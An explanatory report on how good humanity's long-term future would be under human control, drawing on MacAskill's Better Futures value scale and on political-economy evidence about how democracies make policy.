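# How good the long-term future would be if humanity kept control of it

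## What is being asked: human control, outcomes and how they are valued

Humanity might last for millions of years and spread well beyond Earth. Much of the writing about that prospect is about whether people will get that far, or whether a pandemic, a war or an AI system beyond human control will stop them. This report is about how good we should expect the long-term future to be if humanity survives and people decide how it goes, rather than AI systems or blind competition. That future might be close to the best possible, or it might be pleasant enough to live in but still far worse than what the same people could have made with the same resources.

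How good the future would be under human control matters to anyone choosing what to work on now. If people who keep control will very probably build something close to the best possible world, most of the danger comes earlier, and the priority is survival. If they will probably settle for a small fraction of what they could have had, improving the quality of the future may do more good than making survival more likely. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for taking the second possibility seriously, and his essay series *Better Futures* (2025) uses rough numbers to compare the two priorities. Interpreting those numbers requires a definition of control and a way of measuring how good a future is.

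### Who decides

Human control here means that humans, or successors they endorse, make the decisions that determine how the long-term future goes. The definition includes successors because people might hand over power on purpose. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes AI systems taking power against human wishes from people knowingly choosing to share it. He worries that people will lose control before they understand what is at stake, but he does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI. Under this definition, a chosen handover counts as human control and a seizure does not, even if the two led to similar worlds.

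Human survival is different from human control. People could live on for a very long time, well looked after by machines, but with no say in anything important. It is also at least conceivable that humanity could endorse digital successors and then die out, and the future would still go the way people had decided.

Human control includes control by a few people. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, describe an extreme case in which a small group uses AI to gain unprecedented power and subjugates everyone else for a long period. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi similarly counts humanity as having chosen if some group of humans once decided what goals to give the AI systems that run everything afterwards. Democratic control, where those who decide answer to the people they govern, is much narrower. *The Choice Transition*,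 an essay about the point at which deliberate steering might come to dominate history, treats a liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate as one special case. A single ruler or a coalition with mixed aims could also do the steering.

Human control excludes a future that nobody steers. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, as it may have done when farming societies displaced hunter-gatherers. A compromise that leaves every party dissatisfied still counts as chosen, and so as human control, if the dominant actors could have agreed to it beforehand.

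These conditions can conflict. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) argued that if unguided evolution leads to a terrible outcome by default, the only way to avoid it is a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top. Assadi points out that moves towards a world government also raise the risk of a global tyranny. An attempt to bring evolution under human control may therefore give a few people permanent control.

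*The Choice Transition* describes people today as only partly steering the future, because they foresee long-run consequences poorly, care about them only somewhat, and coordinate badly. The modern world, with its nuclear weapons and changing climate, does not look much like what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. So humanity does not yet have full control that it could keep or lose. It is also hard to say which futures would count as human-controlled. In a supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Philip Trammell considered sorting futures this way, but gave up partly because they found the dividing line "very blurry".

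The term "human control" can be used loosely as long as the writer says which humans are in control, because how good the future would be depends on who they are. Clarke and Whittlestone note that a future shaped by human values need not be better than one shaped by competition, because that depends on whose values gain influence and how well they represent everyone else's interests. A forecast for a world of accountable governments does not apply to a world run by one family.

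### A scale for futures

The word "good" is too vague for comparing possible futures. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill and published by their employer, the research organisation Forethought, sets out a numerical scale. Extinction with no morally valuable successor has a value of 0, and a best feasible future has a value of 1. Every other future is valued by comparing it with gambles between those two.

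A future's value comes from comparing a guarantee of that future with a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. A best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, so the gamble is worth *p*. The future's value is the *p* at which the guarantee and the gamble are equally good. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as an even gamble between a best feasible future and extinction, and 0.1 if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future. Futures worse than extinction have values below 0, and values above 1 are possible in principle because things could go better than "best feasible".

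That last phrase is a technical term for a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which means the odds of doing better are one in ten thousand. Defining the top of the scale by likelihood avoids a problem Carlsmith found with talk of humanity's "potential". If potential means the best future still open, then wonderful futures remain open even to a totalitarian regime, because it could choose them if it wanted, in the sense that anyone could jump out of a window, however unlikely they are to do it. But the percentile benchmark depends on one's beliefs. Someone who learns that the best outcomes are out of reach may lower the top of the scale, and every other future then scores higher without having improved. MacAskill and Trammell therefore keep the original benchmark when they compare estimates before and after some change.

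The numbers also depend on a moral view. Two people who agree on every fact about a future can value it differently, for example because one cares far more about the number of lives in it. The method works for any moral view that can rank all gambles consistently, as standard expected-utility theory requires. This includes views on which some acts are wrong however good their results, but excludes views on which some futures can't be compared.

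Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best, or a eutopia, if it is worth at least 0.9 on the scale, and mostly-great if it is worth at least 0.5. In this report, an ordinary future is one that falls well short of what was possible without being a catastrophe for those who live in it. It has no exact cut-off, but it lies below the mostly-great threshold. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so going from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth just as much as going from 0.10 to 0.20.

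One imagined society, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, is the test case for much of the debate. At any time, a hundred billion people live in it, on Earth or beyond it as they prefer, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures to join. Science keeps advancing without endangering anyone. Bargaining has replaced fighting, nature has recovered, and there is very little suffering among humans, animals or non-biological beings.

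Most people would take that world at once. Moral views differ on whether it scores high or low, but the definitions allow a low score, because the scale measures value as a fraction of the best, not how life in that world would feel. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill draws a comparison with Cockaigne, the medieval land of plenty where nobody grew old and the food never ran out. He suggests that medieval peasants would probably have seen today's rich countries as something similar, and those countries are nowhere near perfect. Replying to readers in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse warned against taking a tiny fraction to mean an empty future. He said the joy and freedom in a future with that score would be entirely real and could dwarf everything humanity has enjoyed so far.

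If a wonderful future scores only 0.1, then an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with an 89% chance of extinction, is better than a guarantee of the wonderful one. Many people will balk at that. Some of them may be rejecting the score, because anyone who thinks the guarantee is better than the gamble values the wonderful future at more than 0.11, by the definition of the scale. Others may accept that the gamble has the higher expected value and still think it wrong to take. Moorhouse allows for this in the same thread, where he says that the plan with the most expected value need not be the right plan.

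### The average, the middle and the most likely

Nobody knows which future will come about, so any estimate has to summarise a spread of possibilities. The expected quality of the future is the probability-weighted average of the values of the futures that could follow, given survival and human control. It can lie a long way from the median, which is the value with as much probability above it as below, and from the single most likely outcome. An invented example with four possible futures shows how far:

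| Future | Probability | Value | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 45% | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Pleasant | 30% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Very good | 15% | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| Best feasible | 10% | 1.00 | 0.100 |

In this table, the most likely outcome is worth 0.02 and the median is 0.10, but the average is almost exactly 0.20. Half of that average comes from a future with a one-in-ten chance. The future here will probably be ordinary, yet its expected value is a fifth of the best future's. Evidence that the future will probably be ordinary would therefore not by itself establish its expected value.

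Bad outcomes can likewise lower the average. If five percentage points of probability move from the dull future to one worth −2, twice as bad as the best is good, the average drops by half, to about 0.10, but the median and the most likely outcome don't change.

### Survival against quality

MacAskill's calculation multiplies two factors. "Surviving" is the probability of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. He describes 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing as close to his own views, which makes the future worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Raising Surviving to 100% would increase that to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Raising Flourishing to 100% instead would increase it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would add as much value as making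 survival certain.

With *S* for survival and *F* for quality, the gain from perfect quality divided by the gain from perfect survival is *S*(1 − *F*) / [*F*(1 − *S*)]. This ratio equals one when *S* and *F* are the same, and otherwise perfecting the lower factor adds more value. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimate of quality. If survival stays at 80% but quality would be 90%, the result reverses, with perfect survival adding 0.18 and perfect quality only 0.08. The ratio grows quickly as quality falls. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the supplement by MacAskill and Trammell, gives ratios from 1.9 to 9,801 for combinations of *S* and *F* that the two find reasonable, and their own guess is on the order of 100.

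The figure of 36 compares complete solutions, which nobody has for either problem. On the same assumptions, a gain of one percentage point in quality is worth 8 times as much as a gain of one percentage point in survival. Neither ratio accounts for how hard it is to gain a percentage point, and MacAskill regards doubts about this as the strongest objection to his case. He concludes only that work on quality has roughly the same priority as work on survival. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), a later paper by his colleagues at Forethought, gives a further reason to discount work on quality. A low average chance of a great future may combine some suspicion that such a future is almost impossible with some suspicion that it is very easy to reach, and effort makes little difference in either case. On the numbers in Forethought's summary, allowing for this makes work on quality look about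 half as promising.

The two factors may also be correlated. MacAskill and Trammell imagine a world that is equally likely to be well run, with quality at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with quality at 1% and a 38% risk. Average quality is still 10% and average risk is still 20%. But if someone averts a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they did so in the badly run world, so the future they saved has an expected quality of only 1.9%.

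One commenter on MacAskill's post thought it far too optimistic to put the chance of survival close to its maximum. MacAskill replied that if the future's quality is at 10% of its maximum, there is still more to gain from improving quality than from improving survival, as long as the risk to survival is below 90%. He conceded that the argument gets much weaker as that risk rises.

His 10% averages over every future that escapes near-total loss, including some in which AI systems are in charge, so it is not quite an estimate of how well people would do if they kept control. If *h* is the share of those futures that are under human control, *H* is their expected quality, and *N* is the expected quality of the others, then *F* = *hH* + (1 − *h*)*N*. If half are under human control, an overall 10% is equally consistent with *H* at 18% and *N* at 2%, or *H* at 5% and *N* at 15%. On *H* itself,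 the same commenter thought that if AI systems do what their operators intend, humans will be in charge, and most humans, given long enough to think about it, will want the future to flourish. On that view, solving the problem of control probably also secures a near-best future.

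## The argument from democratic policy to an ordinary future

People who expect a near-best future under human control often begin with what humans would want if they had long enough to think. Another place to begin is how people already make decisions together. Democratic governments seldom choose the best policy on offer, or the worst. If people settle the long-term future in much the same way, perhaps it will turn out much the same. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

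1. Democratic government, a leading example of shared human decision-making, usually produces policy that is neither terrible nor ideal.
2. If humanity keeps control, people will make the big decisions about the long-term future by similar processes of compromise.
3. Whatever makes policy middling now will still operate when they make those decisions.
4. So the future will probably be middling.

This is an argument by analogy, and it needs all three premises. It needs premise 2 because human control could also mean rule by one person or family, and the record of democracies might not apply to them. It needs premise 3 because that record might be out of date. For example, if policy is poor mainly because voters know too little, cheap and reliable advice could improve it. Someone who is 80% confident in each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 51% confident that all three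 are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The chance of a middling future could be higher than that, because a dictator with unambitious tastes would also produce one.

Compromise might produce middling results because a group that can block what it finds terrible can usually also block what somebody else finds ideal. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, a list of reasons for hope and worry about where civilisation is heading, describes the aggregate of preferences that now steers society as "more moderate and more reliably benevolent" than a random individual's values. It also lists the worry that AI could end this by letting one person's wishes prevail.

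Moderation can make extreme futures less likely without making the expected future better. Suppose, as a toy model, that each of a hundred groups, acting alone, would create a future whose value is an independent draw from a distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If a compromise between them is worth the average of the hundred, its expected value is still 0.1, but its standard deviation falls to 0.02. A future worth 0.5 is then twenty standard deviations above the mean instead of two, so great futures almost disappear along with terrible ones. Real compromises don't average values so neatly, and they can do better or worse than this. Still, evidence that shared decisions avoid extremes is only evidence about how widely outcomes vary, and those outcomes could be centred almost anywhere on the scale.

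### Versions of the argument

Writers who make this argument usually do so in passing and state only some of its premises. Lovre's *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* starts from a story that he attributes to the online rationalist community. In his version, which he calls extremely simplified, someone builds an incredibly powerful AI, and then either everyone dies or the world becomes close to a utopia. A graph of that forecast has one peak near 0% of the possible value and another near 100%. Lovre expects the future to look more like the present, "a compromise between many different stakeholders, including individual humans".

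His reasons are mostly about AI. He expects it to improve gradually and unevenly, so weaker systems will already have changed the world, and probably made it more resilient, before any system could permanently disempower humanity. He also thinks trading with AIs will be easier than people often suppose, and that alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, may well be relatively easy. But he thinks humanity is somewhat unlikely to then attempt anything as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

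So Lovre expects compromise, but he doesn't infer its quality from how democracies have performed. He mentions democracy only once, remarking that the modern world is too complicated for most people and "hence democracy fails". He recommends AI advisers that don't flatter their users, and if these worked, they would remove one of the causes that must persist for premise 3 to hold. His forecast is also less specific than the argument's conclusion. He expects a distribution without two strong peaks, which could have a single peak in the middle or be spread so evenly that ruin and near-utopia both remain quite possible.

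An online essay that its author no longer endorses comes closer to making the whole argument. The author expected a state, a group of states or a new international organisation to control superintelligent AI through something like today's political institutions. The author thought those institutions would struggle to agree on any radical plan for the resources of space, because few voters, interest groups or officials want one. The default result might well be a "pretty good" future, in the author's view, excellent by everyday standards but far below what was possible.

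The essay's main example is a bargain called Earthly Utopia. Human civilisation gets ten billion years on Earth, and almost every life is better than the best life anyone has lived so far, but people may never use resources from outside the solar system. The author thought today's elites, or almost any other group of humans, would overwhelmingly choose this over the status quo. Wiser versions of the same people would more likely call it the worst mistake ever made. Whether they would be right depends on whether value keeps growing as more resources are put to good use. If it levels off early, Earthly Utopia could be close to the best possible future.

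One reader doubted that such a future was likely or stable, since most visions of humanity's future involve expansion into space, and many people who think seriously about the subject want a great outcome. The author attributed this to a selection effect, because the people who have thought about the long-term future so far are not a representative sample.

Earthly Utopia fits rather awkwardly with an argument from democratic policy. In the bargain, people get exactly what they want, and any loss comes from their wanting too little, whereas governments are commonly criticized for failing to deliver what voters want. Better institutions would not make people want more, and might make the modest outcome more certain. Premise 3 could therefore be true either because procedures stay bad or because wishes stay modest.

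*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum post, makes the most direct inference from past performance. It uses the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how people would handle a gradual rise in AI capabilities. Its central claim is that "the median outcome is usually what will happen", so forecasters should mostly ignore the best and worst cases. The post argues that a purely positive outcome would take more competence than governments have, and that people who fear extinction are almost certainly worrying too much.

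This is wrong as a general claim about medians, because outcomes near the median can be unlikely. If a future has a 49% chance of being worth 0, a 2% chance of being worth 0.5 and a 49% chance of being worth 1, the median is 0.5, but that outcome will almost certainly not happen. A commenter also objected that the median outcome might itself be ruin, and gave two possible sets of odds. In one, humanity has roughly even chances of a fairly good world and a fairly bad one. In the other, there is a 97% chance that AI kills everyone or does something worse. Advice to expect the median doesn't help decide which set of odds is right.

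### What "middling" could mean

"Middling" can mean three things that are easy to confuse. It can mean better than some real alternative regimes and worse than others. It can mean near the middle of a ranking of possible outcomes from worst to best. Or it can mean about half as good as the best outcome, which is a value of around 0.5 on the scale for futures.

Suppose that a government can choose any of a hundred policies. The second-best is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on down the list. The fiftieth, in the middle of the ranking, is worth 2% of the best. If value instead fell in even steps from the best policy to a worthless last one, the fiftieth would be worth about half as much as the best. We can't work out a policy's value from its rank unless we know how value is spread across the options, and we can't learn that just from seeing which option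 the government chose.

The premises support the comparison with other regimes fairly well. Researchers can observe how democracies and autocracies have performed, and if premises 2 and 3 hold, the result also applies to the long-term future. A future that people settle by compromise should be better than one under a cruel tyrant, and worse than one that a wiser and better coordinated humanity would have made. Few people would dispute this ranking, but it barely constrains the future's value, which could be 0.8 or 0.001.

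The meaning of a ranking depends on what we rank. If we weight outcomes by how likely they are under human control, the future has a 50% chance of landing in the middle half by definition, whatever the facts about democracy. If we count every conceivable future once, whoever draws up the list determines where the middle is. Premise 1 is informative when there is a definite set of options, such as the policies a government was choosing between, but nobody has an agreed list of options for the next million years.

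The argument gives the least support to the claim that the future will be worth about half of the best. When critics call a policy mediocre, they are comparing it with the best that a government could have done with the money, technology and population it had. The scale for futures instead compares each future with the best feasible one. A government that secured half of the available benefit on every issue for a century might leave behind a future worth 0.5, or 0.9, or almost nothing, depending on which of its decisions mattered in the long run. The claim also depends on where the scale's zero point is, because if the worst future is as bad as the best is good, a future halfway between them is no better than extinction.

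Predicting a future half as good as the best one would also be surprisingly optimistic. Half is the threshold for a mostly-great future, and it is five times the 10% that MacAskill uses for the average quality of futures that escape near-total loss. Observing that governments muddle along is not enough to justify so high an estimate.

### The same record as grounds for confidence

Other writers are hopeful about the same governments. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare today's warnings about the far future with Marx's prediction of a crisis that liberal societies then avoided. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post that touches on how to distribute the power AI brings, attributes America's 250 years of survival and success to its checks and balances, since its presidents have not all been saints or geniuses.

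Predictions of disaster may generally be too gloomy. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a bad outcome. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and forecasters often confuse predictions with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts. His examples include the Y2K computer bug and fears about running out of resources. Readers offered the First World War, the sinking of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples. Schubert answered that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than others expect. Another reader suggested testing this on a representative sample of past warnings, but admitted that collecting one would be hard.

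Schubert also listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the danger arrives too fast or is hard to see, voters have more immediate concerns, or countries are in conflict or leave the effort to one another. A drift into an ordinary future meets at least two of these conditions, so the ability to avert visible disasters might not help much. The drift would be hard to see because life would be pleasant, and voters would probably have more immediate concerns than whether galaxies were put to good use.

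In a 2013 Carnegie Council talk, *The Confidence Trap*, the Cambridge politics professor David Runciman argued that democracies make more mistakes than other systems but also correct more. He took the idea from Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote about American democracy in the 1830s. In the first half of 1918, many people in Western capitals feared that democracies were not up to total war against an autocracy. On Runciman's account, the democracies won because they could abandon their mistakes and Germany's military rulers could not, but they then squandered the victory. In 1974 commentators again predicted disaster, but the democracies adapted, while the communist regimes of Eastern Europe ran up the debts that would destroy them. Runciman concluded that the adaptability that rescues democracies in a crisis also stops them from making the most of a victory.

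His history therefore supports both readings of the record. A society that avoids disaster but wastes its victories gets outcomes that are neither terrible nor excellent, so someone can accept the whole hopeful case and still expect an ordinary future. Avoiding disaster does matter for the expected quality of the future, because even a small risk of a terrible outcome can greatly lower the average.

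Democracies may not always avoid disaster, either. In *Flirting with Disaster*, a review of the book behind Runciman's talk, Plattner (2014) notes that the crisis of 1933 destroyed Germany's Weimar Republic and led to the Nazi conquest of much of Europe. Runciman is not reassured by a century of narrow escapes. He thinks democracies put off dealing with problems because they trust themselves to adapt later, and he compares this to a game of chicken, which is harmless until it goes wrong.

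### Whether solving alignment would be enough

Lovre was responding to the view that solving alignment brings something close to utopia, which rules out an ordinary future. On that view, forecasting requires little more than the probability of doom and the date when powerful AI arrives, and the quality of human decision-making hardly matters. Lovre doesn't attribute this view to anyone in particular.

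One could object that a wide variety of futures are near-best, so society would reach one without deliberately trying. Forethought calls this the "easy eutopia" view. Even if few futures are near-best, people with an aligned superintelligence might reach one by asking it how to make the future as good as possible and following its advice. But an aligned AI does what its operators intend, and they might intend something else, such as national advantage, a permanent place for their own religion, or Earthly Utopia. They might never ask the question, or they might dislike the answer and ignore it. Solving alignment would help people get what they want, but the argument from democratic policy is about what they want and how they combine their wishes.

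An optimist can also reject premise 3. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* gives as one reason for hope that most people would like the world to be good for the beings in it, as long as they don't have to give up too much, and technology should keep reducing what they have to give up. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, rejected the common fear that competition will make empathy vanish, and his median expectation was a future "much more altruistic than the present". If selfishness is the main obstacle to good policy today, either smaller sacrifices or more altruism should lead to better decisions. But if the main obstacle is ignorance, or the difficulty of getting millions of people who disagree to act together, kinder voters could still end up with mediocre policy.

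## How far democratic policy falls short, and why

The first premise is that democratic policy is usually neither terrible nor ideal. Testing it means comparing democratic policy with the policy of other kinds of government, and with the best policy the same government could have chosen. Economists and political scientists have tried to make both comparisons, and they have several explanations of why elected governments pass up good policies. Only some of these explanations give a reason to expect policy to fall between terrible and ideal. Others imply that it will be worse than it could be, or that it will stay as it is.

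### What voters want and what they know

The simplest explanation of moderate policy is the median voter model, which the economists Duncan Black and Anthony Downs developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Suppose five voters have to choose a tax rate. Their favourite rates are 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%, and each prefers rates closer to their own favourite. A candidate who proposes 30% will beat anyone who proposes more, because the three voters who want 30% or less will vote for the lower rate. They will also beat anyone who proposes less, with the votes of the three who want 30% or more. Two parties that want to win will therefore both move towards 30%, the median voter's favourite.

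Majority voting can pull policy to the middle of what voters want, but that policy may be far from the middle of the range from worst to best. If nearly everyone wants something foolish, so does the median voter. Majority voting also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose a park would cost each of five residents $20, and they value it at $0, $0, $10, $100 and $100. The park is worth $210 in total and costs $100, but three of the five will vote against it.

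In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Downs argued that it's rational for most voters to stay ignorant. If better government would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and the chance that one vote decides the election is one in ten million, then studying the candidates has an expected benefit of a tenth of a cent. Voters who care about everyone else have more reason to study, because their vote could help millions of people, but many still won't. For example, Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that Americans who oppose spending on disaster preparedness mostly lack information or have misconceptions about its advantages over relief (WashU, *Preparation versus relief*, 2021). Lack of experience with disasters did not explain their opposition.

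Voter ignorance makes policy worse than it could be, because politicians get little credit for good work that nobody notices. But it gives no particular reason to expect policy to end up in the middle. If ignorant voters made random mistakes, about as many would err in each direction, and the median voter might still want the right thing.

Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) argues that voters' mistakes are systematic. Caplan compared how ordinary Americans and professional economists answered a 1996 survey, and found that the public was much more inclined to blame foreign aid, immigration and trade for the country's economic problems. Much of the gap remained after he adjusted for differences such as income and education. His explanation extends Downs's: a false belief about trade does almost no harm to the voter who holds it, so people have little reason to give up beliefs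 they like. Economists may have biases of their own, but if Caplan is right, shared errors shift the median voter's views, and policy shifts with them. The result will be worse than the best policy, and could be terrible if the mistake is serious enough.

### Lobbies, vetoes and fear of reform

Even well-informed voters can lose to a small group with a lot at stake. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why, and American sugar quotas are the standard example. Suppose, in invented round numbers, that a quota costs each of 300 million consumers $10 a year and gives each of 5,000 growers an extra $400,000. Consumers lose $3 billion and growers gain $2 billion, so the country loses $1 billion overall. But no consumer will organise a campaign over $10, while any grower would pay for a lobbyist. Concentrated interests therefore make policy worse than it could be, and often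 move it away from what the median voter would choose, as the quota does here.

George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), studied how policy depends on the number of people or bodies who must agree to a change. Suppose spending on a programme can range from 0 to 10 and is now 1. The lower house wants 3, the upper house wants 7, and each will accept any change that brings spending closer to what it wants. The upper house will accept any increase, but the lower house will accept nothing above 5, so the two can agree on anything up to 5. If a president who wants 2 also has a veto, the limit falls to 3. If spending starts at 5 instead, the two houses cannot agree on any change, because one wants less and the other wants more.

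Vetoes keep policy close to what it was, so how good the result is depends on how good the existing policy was. A policy that nobody can change may also get worse as the world changes.

Voters can block reforms that would benefit most of them, even when no lobby or veto stands in the way. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed that this can happen when people can't tell in advance who will gain. Suppose a trade reform would give 51 of 100 voters $5 each and cost the other 49 voters $1 each, for a net gain of $206. If everyone knows which group they are in, the reform passes. Now suppose 49 voters know they will gain, and the other 51 know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of those 51 expects to lose about 76 cents, so the reform fails by 51 votes to 49.

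If a government had imposed this reform anyway, 51 voters would have been better off and voted to keep it. When a reform looks good beforehand but hurts most people, voters will find out and can repeal it. So democracies can correct the bad reforms they try, but they don't discover the benefits of the good ones they reject. This keeps policy close to the status quo and worse than it could be. A later comment on the article, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), gives another reason why reforms may last. People move into work that a reform favours and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it beforehand had they fully known its effects.

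### The case that democracies choose well

The economist Donald Wittman argued in *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results* (1989) that democratic markets work as well as economic ones, and that earlier writers had greatly exaggerated how badly informed voters are and how easily politicians can betray them. His argument rests on competition between politicians. If the sugar quota wastes $1 billion, a challenger could win votes by promising to end it, and could even compensate the growers out of the savings. Voters don't need to study sugar policy, because rival candidates have a strong incentive to tell them about each other's failures.

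In *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995), Wittman added that nearly every argument for the efficiency of economic markets applies equally well to political ones. An economist who trusts people to choose a car but not a government therefore needs to explain the difference.

One such explanation is that a voter loses almost nothing by casting a bad vote, unlike a buyer who wastes money on a bad car. *From Friedman to Wittman*, a reply to Wittman's 1989 article, accepts much of his criticism of economists but rejects his assumption that voters are rational, citing extensive evidence that their beliefs are systematically biased, especially about economics. Competition doesn't solve this problem, because candidates who want to win will offer voters what they mistakenly want.

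A review in Mises Daily, which publishes free-market economics, criticizes Wittman for leaving his standard of efficiency vague. His claim also became weaker, from democratic markets working "as well as" economic markets in 1989 to both working "well" in 1995. The standard matters because if an efficient policy is the best one available after counting every cost of informing voters and negotiating agreements, almost any existing policy might qualify. Such a policy could still be far worse than what a better informed society would choose.

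The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, gives a more precise argument for majority rule. If voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger electorate. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 63% of the time with 11 voters and 99.9% of the time with 1,001.

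Shared errors can destroy this advantage. Suppose voters are right 70% of the time on half of all questions but only 40% of the time on the other half, where a popular misconception leads them astray. The average voter is still right 55% of the time, but the majority behaves very differently:

| Number of voters | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
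| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 58% |
| 101 | 84% | 51% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 50% |

A large electorate in the last column is almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second. It does worse than a single voter picked at random. Copying has a milder effect. Suppose a million people each vote the way one of five equally popular newspapers tells them to, and each newspaper is independently right 55% of the time. The majority is then right only 59% of the time, the same as if there were five independent voters.

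The theorem therefore implies that majority voting copes well with random ignorance but badly with systematic error, so much depends on whether Caplan is right that voters' errors are systematic. It also covers only the choice between the options on the ballot, so an electorate that always picks the better of two candidates may still get a mediocre programme.

### Compared with other regimes

There is a lot of data on how well democracies perform, a question theory doesn't settle. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it. It estimates that democratising raises GDP per person by about 20% over the following 25 years, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

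Earlier researchers often found that democracy had no effect on economic growth, or a negative one. Acemoglu and colleagues think many of them overlooked that countries tend to democratise during an economic slump, so new democracies start out poor. Acemoglu said in MIT News' *Democracy fosters economic growth* that a new democracy is not noticeably richer after five or six years, and that the gains come later. To account for the slump, their study compared countries with similar recent GDP, after allowing for permanent differences between them. This works only if the countries that democratised would otherwise have grown like the rest.

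As a check, the study also estimated the effect from regional waves of democratisation, which are less likely to depend on one country's own prospects, and found about 25%. Estimates from the main method ranged from 8.5% to 29.5% after 25 years, depending on the estimator and how many years of past GDP it included. All of these estimates are positive, but the benefit is modest compared with the differences between rich and poor countries. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that democratising North Korea would bring its institutions closer to those of an average electoral democracy, not turn it into South Korea. Electoral democracies in 2010 included Bangladesh and Nepal.

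Democracies may also choose much the same policies as nondemocracies. Mulligan, Sala-i-Martin and Gil (2003), in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990. They did not find the differences they expected voting to make in policies on redistribution and efficiency. The clearest difference was that democracies did less to restrict competition for public office.

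Famine provides striking evidence that democracy prevents disasters. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that faces an election has a strong reason to respond. India had a major famine in 1943 under British rule and has had nothing comparable since independence, whereas roughly 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958–61. Critics have named Bihar in 1966–67 and Niger in 2005 as exceptions, and whether they are right depends partly on how many deaths count as a famine.

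Sen did not think this made India a success. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that if India had had China's ordinary death rate, the lives saved every eight years would have outnumbered the deaths in the Chinese famine. Indian democracy prevented the kind of disaster that brings down governments but allowed a steady loss of life that was at least as large.

If democracy mainly prevents extremes, democracies should also vary less than autocracies, and in economic growth they do. *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance* (Almeida and Ferreira, 2002) found that growth rates vary more among autocracies, and also vary more over time within them. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studied leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes. It found that a change of leader affected growth most in autocracies, where fewer institutions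 constrain the leader. These findings fit the idea that shared decisions protect countries from very bad rulers but also deprive them of very good ones.

Whether democracies vary less than other countries in income and health depends on the measure. In the data that Acemoglu and colleagues used, child mortality averages 33 per 1,000 births in democracies and 77 in other countries, with standard deviations of 33 and 48. So democracies vary less in absolute terms but more in proportion to their average. Income per person varies much more among democracies, with a standard deviation of about $9,300 against $3,800. These are raw comparisons, and much of the difference in the averages must arise because rich countries are more often democracies. They show that democracy doesn't make countries more alike on every outcome.

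### Compared with the best available policy

Measuring policy against the best alternative is harder, because it requires estimating what would have happened under a different policy. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, did this for American disaster spending, using data from over 3,000 counties and five presidential elections. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

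Increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county raised the governing party's share of the vote there by about 0.8 percentage points, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect. Voters didn't reward preparedness projects even when they started and finished within one presidential term, which counts against blaming short-sightedness or the difficulty of knowing which president deserves credit for a slow project. Voters responded to relief paid directly to individuals but showed no significant response to relief for whole communities.

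Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness by comparing the damage counties suffered after spending more or less on it. A 1% increase in spending reduced damage in the next four-year election cycle by about 0.1%. Because total damage was much larger than spending on preparedness, each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage within one cycle and about $15 over the life of the investment. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for a single cycle. It's also an average over projects that governments chose to fund, so the next project they funded would probably return less.

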